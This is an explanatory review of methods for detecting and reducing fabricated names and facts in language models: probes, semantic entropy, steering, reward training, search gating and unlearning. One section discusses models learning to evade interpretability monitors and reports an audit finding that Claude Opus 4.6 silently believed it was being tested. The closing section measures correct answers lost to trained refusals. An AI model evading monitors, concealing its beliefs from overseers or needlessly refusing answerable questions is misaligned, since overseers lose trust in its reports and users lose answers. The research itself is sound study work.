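Broader comparisons give little reason to expect better detection from SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested them on many classification tasks and concluded that the advantages reported earlier were "illusory" when SAEs were compared with strong enough alternatives. Probes built on SAE latents also performed poorly when the test data differed from the training data.

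SAE latents may be more useful than the original vectors when a detector can use only a few numbers. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the two in Llama 2 7B on the related problem of detecting answers that depart from a supplied document. They did about equally well when the detector could use many numbers. With fewer, the original vectors lost accuracy faster, because an SAE gathers the relevant information into a small number of latents.

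This makes sense because an SAE computes its latents from the vector and cannot add information to it. Latents can make a detector easier to understand, as with the one for 1993. For accuracy alone, a plain linear probe is the obvious starting point.

### Catching invented names as the model writes them

Most of these detectors give one score to a whole question or answer. A long answer can mix real court cases with invented ones, and a single score doesn't show which ones to distrust. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*).

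Models wrote long, detailed answers about science, famous people, academic references and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, citations and similar items, searched the web for each, and labelled it as supported or not. A probe 95% of the way through the model's layers learned to predict these labels. An item's score is the highest score of any token in it. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last two digits may be wrong, so averaging over the phrase would dilute the signal.

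They also tried a version that adds a small number of trainable weights (*adapters*) to the model. It detects more errors but can change what the model writes, so they tested penalties that keep the model's behaviour close to the original. The table shows the AUROC of each method for Llama 3.3 70B, and how many errors the adapter version caught when it falsely flagged 10% of correct cases.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Errors caught |
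|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The medical and mathematical tests used kinds of questions that were absent from training. But the probes need to be trained on long answers. Those trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long text, regardless of how many trivia examples they were trained on.

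Errors in the labels probably lower these scores. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. In a separate test, the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

Items were labeled as invented when Claude found too little evidence for them, so an obscure but real person could get the same label as a fictional one. A probe trained on these labels may partly learn to detect obscurity. Its test results would then overstate how well it works for questions about obscure real people, such as a village footballer.

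The probes also worked on text from other models, with AUROCs usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on their own model's text. Obeso and colleagues take this as a sign that factual and invented text have general patterns. A good score therefore does not show that the model that wrote the text "knew" it was making something up, since the model reading it may simply not recognise the name. Consistent with this, detectors built on larger models did better, and text written by larger models was harder to judge.

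Obeso and colleagues consider the method too unreliable for production. When they used it to stop Llama 3.3 70B from giving doubtful answers, a meaningful reduction in errors also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

### Asking the same question several times

The main alternative needs no access to the model's internal activity. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They then calculate the *semantic entropy*:

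H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of probability that goes to group i. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If every answer means the same thing, H is 0. If all ten differ and are equally likely, H is ln 10, or 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe on the model's last layer scored 0.69, and did even worse when it was trained on questions from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples. Obeso and colleagues' probes did much better, probably because they used more suitable training data and read every token.

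Stock answers expose the method's weakness. In the earlier example of a blind guess, the model calls an unfamiliar person a footballer 40% of the time, a politician 35% and a musician 25%. The entropy is

H = −(0.40 ln 0.40 + 0.35 ln 0.35 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 1.08

which is high enough to look uncertain. This is the same number as the lowest possible loss in that example, because a model that guesses as well as it can is exactly as uncertain as the facts it lacks. Now suppose that 95% of unfamiliar people in the training text were footballers and the rest were politicians. The entropy of the blind guess drops to

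H = −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.20

The model has no more information about the person than before, but its answers look confident. If each sample has a 95% chance of being "footballer", all ten would be "footballer" about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), giving a measured entropy of zero. The detector would then score the answer the same as a well-known fact.

Real fabrications can be even more stable. Roughly 45% of the invented package names that Spracklen and colleagues tested reappeared on every attempt, so comparing samples would not catch them.

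### Errors that never vary

The idea that fabrications vary across samples is older than semantic entropy. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested it by sampling 200 answers per question. The entropy of those answers had some predictive power but was not a robust sign of knowledge, partly because larger models could give many different answers that were all correct.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, examined the opposite problem, wrong answers that do not vary. They called an error *self-consistent* if 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. They tested several methods on general trivia and science questions to measure how well each separated such errors from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets.

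| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model's activity | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, because these errors have an entropy of zero. Some correct answers vary a little, so the errors can even look safer than correct answers. The probes also lost accuracy but stayed well above chance, so the models' internal activity carries information that the repeated answers do not.

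The last row comes from probes that also read a different model's internal activity as it processes the answer. This helps because models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error every time on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. A second model would help less with a stock value that several models learned from the same text.

Some errors only look consistent because of how the software draws the samples. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a one-token answer, an 80% to 20% split then becomes 94% to 6%, and the entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.22. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) both found more confident hallucinations in Mistral models at 0.5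 than at 1. But these errors also occurred at 1, so the lower temperature cannot account for all of them.

Those two papers concern errors that models make even though they have learned the answer, and Tan and colleagues did not choose their questions for having unfamiliar names. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) provides the closest evidence on templates. It measured the entropy of the model's output as it writes. This signal generally worked but reversed on requests for citations, possibly because their rigid format lets a model produce a fake one with great confidence.

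According to the same paper, entropy becomes less useful as models become more honest, because a model that reliably answers "I don't know" has low entropy, just like one that reliably gives the right answer.

Nobody has yet directly compared sampling with a probe on invented names for which a model has a strong default value. Sampling should fail on these names because the model would give mostly the same answer each time. A probe that reads familiarity should still work, since it depends on the name rather than on how varied the answers are.

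### How many alarms are right

A detector's AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar names are, but the share of its flags that are correct does. Suppose a detector catches 90% of questions about unfamiliar names and falsely flags 10% of the rest. If 50 of 1,000 questions concern unfamiliar names, it catches 45 of them and also flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct.

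| Share of questions about unfamiliar names | Right alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Experiments usually resemble the last row. Half of Ardoin and colleagues' questions were about unknown or invented things, and half of the examples in HalluSAE's test sets were hallucinations. The same detector would look much worse in a service where most people ask about familiar things.

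A stricter threshold can make a larger share of the alarms correct. If it cut false alarms to 1% and still caught 60% of the unfamiliar names, 30 of about 40 alarms would be correct in the 5% case. But the designer has to set the threshold using realistic data. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* warns that thresholds tuned on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions will not carry over to real use.

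Even a correct alarm may be unnecessary, because the model might have declined to answer anyway. If it would have declined 20 of the 50 questions, the detector has at most 30 fabrications to catch. Whether 95 false alarms are acceptable also depends on what they trigger. An extra web search does little harm, but a refusal deprives the user of an answer the model could have given.

### New subjects and larger models

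How well detectors work on new subjects depends heavily on how broadly researchers define the error. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors on individual neurons in five models, using questions from six subjects. The detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on the subject used for training and 0.56 on the others.

The areas tested included judging the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgements and finding security flaws in code. Misreading the sentiment of a sentence is different from making up a fact, so it is unsurprising that a detector trained on trivia misses the error. The result is good evidence against a single signal for all mistakes, but weak evidence about whether a detector trained on invented proteins would work on invented airports.

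*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about general-purpose detectors, none of which beat chance on new data. It recommends narrower definitions and labels for specific stretches of text. Obeso and colleagues' method uses both, and its linear probe did as well on unseen medical questions as on the kind of question it was trained on.

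Lee and colleagues found that the directions separating factual from hallucinated answers were at right angles for different datasets, so a probe that relied only on the direction from one dataset would be useless on another. Familiarity seems to be an exception, at least across the eight categories Ardoin and colleagues tested.

Comparisons between detectors also depend on the test. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes beat sampling methods by at least 0.367 AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the sampling methods must have scored at most 0.633. They did far better in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, so the size of the gap probably depends as much on the test as on the methods.

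Evidence on how model size affects detection is limited. On long factual answers, Obeso's linear probe had an AUROC of 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B. Ardoin and colleagues say the familiarity signal is clearer in Qwen2.5 14B than in the 7B, but average transfer accuracy across their eight training categories was about 86% in both. Model size has more effect on the types of error. Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary between samples became much rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated sampling therefore cannot detect a growing share of the remaining errors.

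## Suppressing fabrication with internal signals and training

Detecting an unfamiliar name only helps if the system acts on it. To keep a model from inventing symptoms when a user asks for the early signs of the made-up Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder, a developer could steer its internal activity away from fabrication, train it to decline such questions, or have it search the web. All of these can also affect the model's answers about real diseases, which might otherwise have been correct.

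### Steering away from confabulation

Ardoin and colleagues used steering to get Llama 3 8B to reply that the disorder did not exist. The usual steering vector for this is the model's average activity on questions about unknown names minus its average on questions about known ones. That difference changes nearly every number in the residual stream, including many that have little to do with familiarity. To get a more selective vector, they took the averages after compressing the activity:

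1. Record the vector at the end of each question about a known or unknown celebrity, in layer 14.
2. Compress these vectors with sparse principal component analysis, as in their detector.
3. Average the compressed vectors separately for known and unknown celebrities.
4. Convert both averages back to full-length vectors and subtract one from the other.

They added the result to layer 14 while the model answered questions about the other categories, such as proteins and airports. Positive strengths push the model towards confabulation, and negative ones push it towards saying it doesn't know. Another copy of Llama 3 classified whether each answer contained invented information, and it matched human labels 95% of the time.

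Confabulation fell steadily as the strength became more negative. At moderate negative strengths, the model still answered nearly all the questions about things it knew. It started to deny knowledge of real things only at extreme negative strengths. At positive strengths, confabulation rose at first and then began to fall, possibly because the added vector was disrupting the text.

A simple threshold could explain why steering affects answers about known things less. Suppose the model declines whenever its familiarity score is below zero, and the score is 1 for the invented disorder, 3 for a rare real disease and 8 for migraine. Steering subtracts the same amount from every score. Subtracting 2 makes the model decline only the question about the invented disorder. Subtracting 4 makes it also decline the question about the rare disease, and subtracting 9 makes it decline all three. Steering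 would therefore suppress answers about obscure real things before answers about famous ones, and a test that uses only famous names would miss this.

The results show that the steered model still answers questions about subjects it knows, but they don't show that its answers stay correct. The judge was instructed to check whether an answer contains information about the subject, not whether that information is right. Even without steering, Llama 3 stated that Hangzhou's airport serves over 1.5 million passengers a day, about five times the traffic of the world's busiest airport.

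Stronger steering also damages the text. Ardoin and colleagues measured this at strengths from −8 to −16, counting an answer as incoherent if it repeated itself or if a judge thought no coherent person could have written it. For the same amount of confabulation, the sparse vector produced less incoherent text than the plain difference of averages. A vector from ordinary principal component analysis did about as well after they removed a quarter of its numbers. Their trade-off chart shows up to about 80% incoherent answers at confabulation rates between 5% and 25%. An unreadable answer contains no invented facts, so a low confabulation rate is weak evidence of improvement unless the text still makes sense.

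Steering also reduced confabulation in two Qwen2.5 models and in Falcon-Mamba 7B. It had smaller side effects on known names in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Ardoin and colleagues still think the method needs much more testing before practical use.

They also found that confabulation seems to be determined before a model writes anything. Asked how doctors identify "Tetracellosis", Llama 3 described a rare congenital disorder marked by four cell layers in the skin. The model's internal activity stayed on the confabulation side of the direction throughout the answer, even though they had derived that direction only from activity at the ends of questions. If this early state determines the rest of the answer, a system needs to intervene before the first word.

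### Training a model to leave out what it does not know

Steering has to be applied every time the model runs, whereas training changes the weights once. For short questions, a developer can replace the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". This changes what the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and Kang's experiments showed that the model then also declines to answer new unfamiliar questions.

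Longer answers are harder to relabel. A good biography of an obscure person keeps the facts the model knows and omits the rest, and writing thousands of such examples by hand is expensive. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, with 2 points for every true fact and a penalty of 3 for every false one. If a detail has probability p of being true, including it earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

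This is positive only if p is above 0.6. A birthplace that is 90% likely to be right adds 1.5 points on average, and one that is 25% likely to be right subtracts 1.75. The model should therefore learn to leave out doubtful details while still answering the question.

FActScore, an automated fact-checker, could count the true and false facts in each answer but was too slow to run throughout training, so Kang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict its scores. A reward model is itself a language model with gaps in its knowledge. When it cannot judge a claim, it predicts the typical reward for unfamiliar claims in its training data.

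The source of a reward model's training data affects whether it rewards fabrication. The standard reward model was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, which could include facts that Llama 2 7B had not learned, so it learned to give high scores to claims it could not check. The *conservative* reward model was trained on Llama 2 7B's own answers. Because it shared a base model with the model that wrote those answers, the claims unfamiliar to it were mostly fabricated, and it learned to score them low.

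They tested both on biographies and on plots of books and films. The table shows the average share of facts that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Training with the conservative reward model cut the share of false facts by about a third for biographies and almost two-thirds for plots, compared with finetuning alone. The number of true facts stayed the same or rose, so the improvement did not come from simply saying less. For the film *The Whales of August*, the finetuned model named a town and the sisters, with errors. The model trained with conservative rewards wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. For *Sam and Friends*, the finetuned model invented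 a yellow dog, while the model trained with conservative rewards correctly described a puppet show but wrongly called it a series of short films.

More than a third of the facts in the biographies were still false. Llama 2 7B is also an old, small model, and Kang and colleagues trained it separately for each task, so the percentages probably don't carry over to a current chatbot. The lesson about reward models should apply more widely, because any model that judges facts will be given some that it can't judge.

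### Using internal activity as the reward

A reward can also come from probes that read a model's internal activity. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire did this with Google's Gemma 3 12B in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They had Gemma write long factual answers, had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web searches, and trained four probes to predict Gemini's verdicts.

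| Probe | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to a claim that someone could check |
| Classification | Whether the claim is a hallucination |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction properly withdraws the claim |
| Correction | Whether a correction replaces the claim with a true one |

When the classification probe flags a claim, the system uses a separate prompt to have the model keep, retract or correct it. During training, the retraction or correction probe scores the response. The system multiplies this score by readability and relevance ratings, so an unreadable correction scores low even if it is true. Retracting is easier to learn than correcting, so the researchers adjusted the rewards to aim for 60 corrections to every 40 retractions. Otherwise the model might have learned to retract claims it could have corrected.

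The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's announcement of the work, gives the test set as 999 questions that the system had not seen in training. The system generated 32 possible responses to each flagged claim, picked the best using the probes, and inserted it into the answer before the model continued. The reduction has three parts:

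| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Inserted corrections improve the text that follows | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions fix the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes while the model writes. The trained weights alone give the 10% reduction. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%.

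The probes caught 56% of the hallucinated claims, and about 15% of the claims they flagged were not hallucinations. Of the hallucinations they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and failed to handle the other 42% properly. It therefore corrected or retracted about a third of all its hallucinations (0.56 × 0.58 = 32%).

The side effects were small. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, versus 63.6 for the original, so its answers had not become vaguer. With corrections inserted, this fell to 59.1. Its score on the MMLU exam dropped by two points, and its scores on nine other tests changed by no more than one point. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the text break down, much as strong steering does.

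The main saving was money. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Using the probes to pick the best of 256 responses to a flagged claim also succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10.

Kang's result may help explain why these rewards worked. The probes were trained on Gemma's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims are presumably often false, so they should be conservative in the same way as Kang's better reward model. Prasad and colleagues did not train probes on another model's answers, which would have tested this. Gemini also provided both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the test would miss any consistent mistakes Gemini made.

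### Whether training wears out the detector

Training a model to satisfy a detector could teach it to evade the detector. The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* describes the fear that if a developer penalises bad thoughts found in a model's activity, the model will learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. Critics call this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique" because it would also destroy a tool that developers need for safety checks.

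Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text the trained model writes, and the probes read the copy's activity. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its internal activity alone. It could still, in principle, learn to write false corrections that fool the probes.

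After training, the researchers ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activity. The probes picked good responses about as well as they did using the frozen copy, so training had not noticeably degraded them. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run of 360 steps. The probes used for detection also still worked, but they were never part of the reward, so this is a weaker test. The researchers accept that longer training might change the result.

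A detector can stay intact even when its score is no longer a useful goal. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study of robot control, SAE features were associated with success in a small pilot, but choosing actions that scored much higher on those features did not make the robot succeed more often. In Goodfire's experiment, Gemini's checks found that false claims had decreased. Such a check is essential because the probe scores alone could not have shown this.

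Developers also want detectors to keep working after training so that they can monitor models in use. Anthropic's interpretability team expects to catch fewer problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). That makes it more urgent to improve and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity.

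*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, in which one language model puts an activation vector into words and a second tries to rebuild the vector from those words. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the descriptions could themselves contain fabrications. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The same approach might one day show in plain words that a model does not recognise a name.

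### Searching when a name is unfamiliar

Searching the web after an alarm is milder than refusing to answer, because a false alarm then only makes the user wait briefly. The detector in the earlier example flagged 140 of 1,000 questions, so a system that searched only after an alarm would run 860 fewer searches than one that searched for every question.

*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI search systems, lists three methods that use a model's internal activity to decide when to search: CtrlA, UAR and SEAKR. Their developers argue that this activity reflects the model's confidence more faithfully than its answers do. Simpler systems search when the model gives its next word a low probability, so a confident stock answer would not trigger a search. Semantic entropy also misses such answers, and an internal signal that reflects only confidence might miss them too.

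Training can also build the decision into the model. *Retrieval as Generation* (2026) presents GRIP, a model that begins its output with one marker if it is going to answer and another if it needs to search. GRIP scored between 39 and 41 with three different search methods, compared with 32 to 34 for a rival system, RobustRAG. The vectors at the end of the prompt form separate clusters for the two choices, but this is weak evidence that GRIP detects missing facts. The model's internal state must differ in some way for it to produce different markers, whatever the reason for its choice.

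*QuCo-RAG* (2025) decides whether to search using statistics from the model's training text instead of internal signals. It argues that these statistics are a firmer basis for a yes-or-no decision than a confidence score, on which a threshold has no clear meaning. "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder" would presumably never appear in the training text, so the system would search. But this method requires access to that text, which most leading developers do not publish. The model may also not have learned a particular fact about something whose name is common, as with the famous bridge whose opening year few texts mention.

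Many searches appear to be unnecessary. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) cites a 2023 result in which searching only when needed cut search calls by about 40% with no loss of accuracy. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, so many probably concerned things a model knows.

A search for an invented disorder should find nothing, and the model still has to treat that as a reason to decline to answer. Loosely related pages could worsen the fabrication by giving the model real symptoms to attach to the false name.

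### Making a known name unfamiliar

Researchers can also use the recognition signal in reverse, to make a model forget someone. A person may have a legal right to have their data deleted, but retraining a large model without that data is too expensive. *Unlearning* methods are meant to remove the knowledge from the trained model instead. Most train the model not to produce certain answers, which can leave the information inside it.

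Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, trained models to process a famous name as if it were unknown. They used the method of Ferrando and colleagues to find known-entity and unknown-entity latents in every layer, keeping those whose activity rates on known and unknown names differed by more than 40 percentage points. They then changed the model's weights to reduce

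loss = Σ max(z + 1, 0) over known-entity latents + Σ max(−z + 1, 0) over unknown-entity latents

Here z is a latent's value at the last token of the name, before the SAE sets weak values to zero. A known-entity latent with a value of 3 adds 4 to the loss, and adds nothing once its value falls to −1. An unknown-entity latent with a value of −2 adds 3, and adds nothing once its value reaches 1. Training therefore has a definite end point, which methods that only push down the probability of certain answers lack, and this is one reason those methods can wreck the model.

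The researchers tested this on 100 real people and compared it with three other methods, each applied in three ways. They stopped training before knowledge about other people dropped by more than 10%.

| Accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Gemma 2 9B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the forgotten person | 81% | 47% | 80% | 57% |
| The same, under adversarial prompts | 82% | 56% | 78% | 63% |
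| Facts about other people | 84% | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| General trivia | 69% | 66% | 68% | 64% |

The best competing methods left accuracy about the forgotten person at 57% in Llama and 72% in Gemma. Yamashita and colleagues also checked whether they could still read words related to the person from the model's activity at the name. Their method removed many of these words, especially in the middle and later layers, while a standard method removed almost none.

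Both models could still answer around half of the questions about a person they had supposedly forgotten. Changing the recognition signal weakens recall without erasing the facts, as expected if familiarity and factual knowledge are partly separate. The evidence that recognition affects recall is indirect, because the training changed weights throughout the model and could have affected recall in other ways.

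The test counted a fact as forgotten if the model's answer did not contain it, so both refusals and fabrications would pass. If a model seldom declines to answer, making a real person unfamiliar to it could replace true statements about them with false ones. That would be little improvement for someone who had asked for their data to be deleted.

### Correct answers lost to caution

Declining a question helps only if the model would have got it wrong. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to decline, it declined 82% of questions that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

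The table applies these rates to 1,000 questions in three situations. The first two use the mix of right and wrong answers that Cheang and colleagues found for the least and most popular people. The third is an invented case in which the model starts with 900 correct answers and 50 errors of each kind.

| Questions about | Correct before | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
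| The least popular people | 50 | 774 | 15 |
| The most popular people | 520 | 318 | 153 |
| Mostly familiar facts | 900 | 55 | 266 |

The same training looks excellent in the first row and poor in the third. If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, the training breaks even in the third row only when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 4.8 points (266 ÷ 55). For the most popular people, a penalty of about half a point is enough. The calculation assumes the model declines at the same rates in every case, but it would probably decline fewer questions about very familiar facts, so the third row may overstate the loss.

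Some correct answers are lost as a deliberate result of the scoring. Under Kang's rewards, a model with a 55% chance of being right should abstain, because answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when that chance is above 60%. Over 100 such questions, abstaining avoids about 45 errors but loses about 55 correct answers. A developer might accept this for questions about drug doses, but probably not for trivia.

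Other losses come from crude control. Brzezinka's steering, for example, could make Gemma 4 decline every question about well-known athletes.

A partial answer usually loses less true information than a refusal. Kang's conservative rewards removed false facts from biographies without reducing the number of true ones, because the model could leave out a doubtful detail and keep the rest. When asked about a village footballer, a model could give his country and position if its confidence in them is fairly high, and answer "I don't know" for his birthplace.
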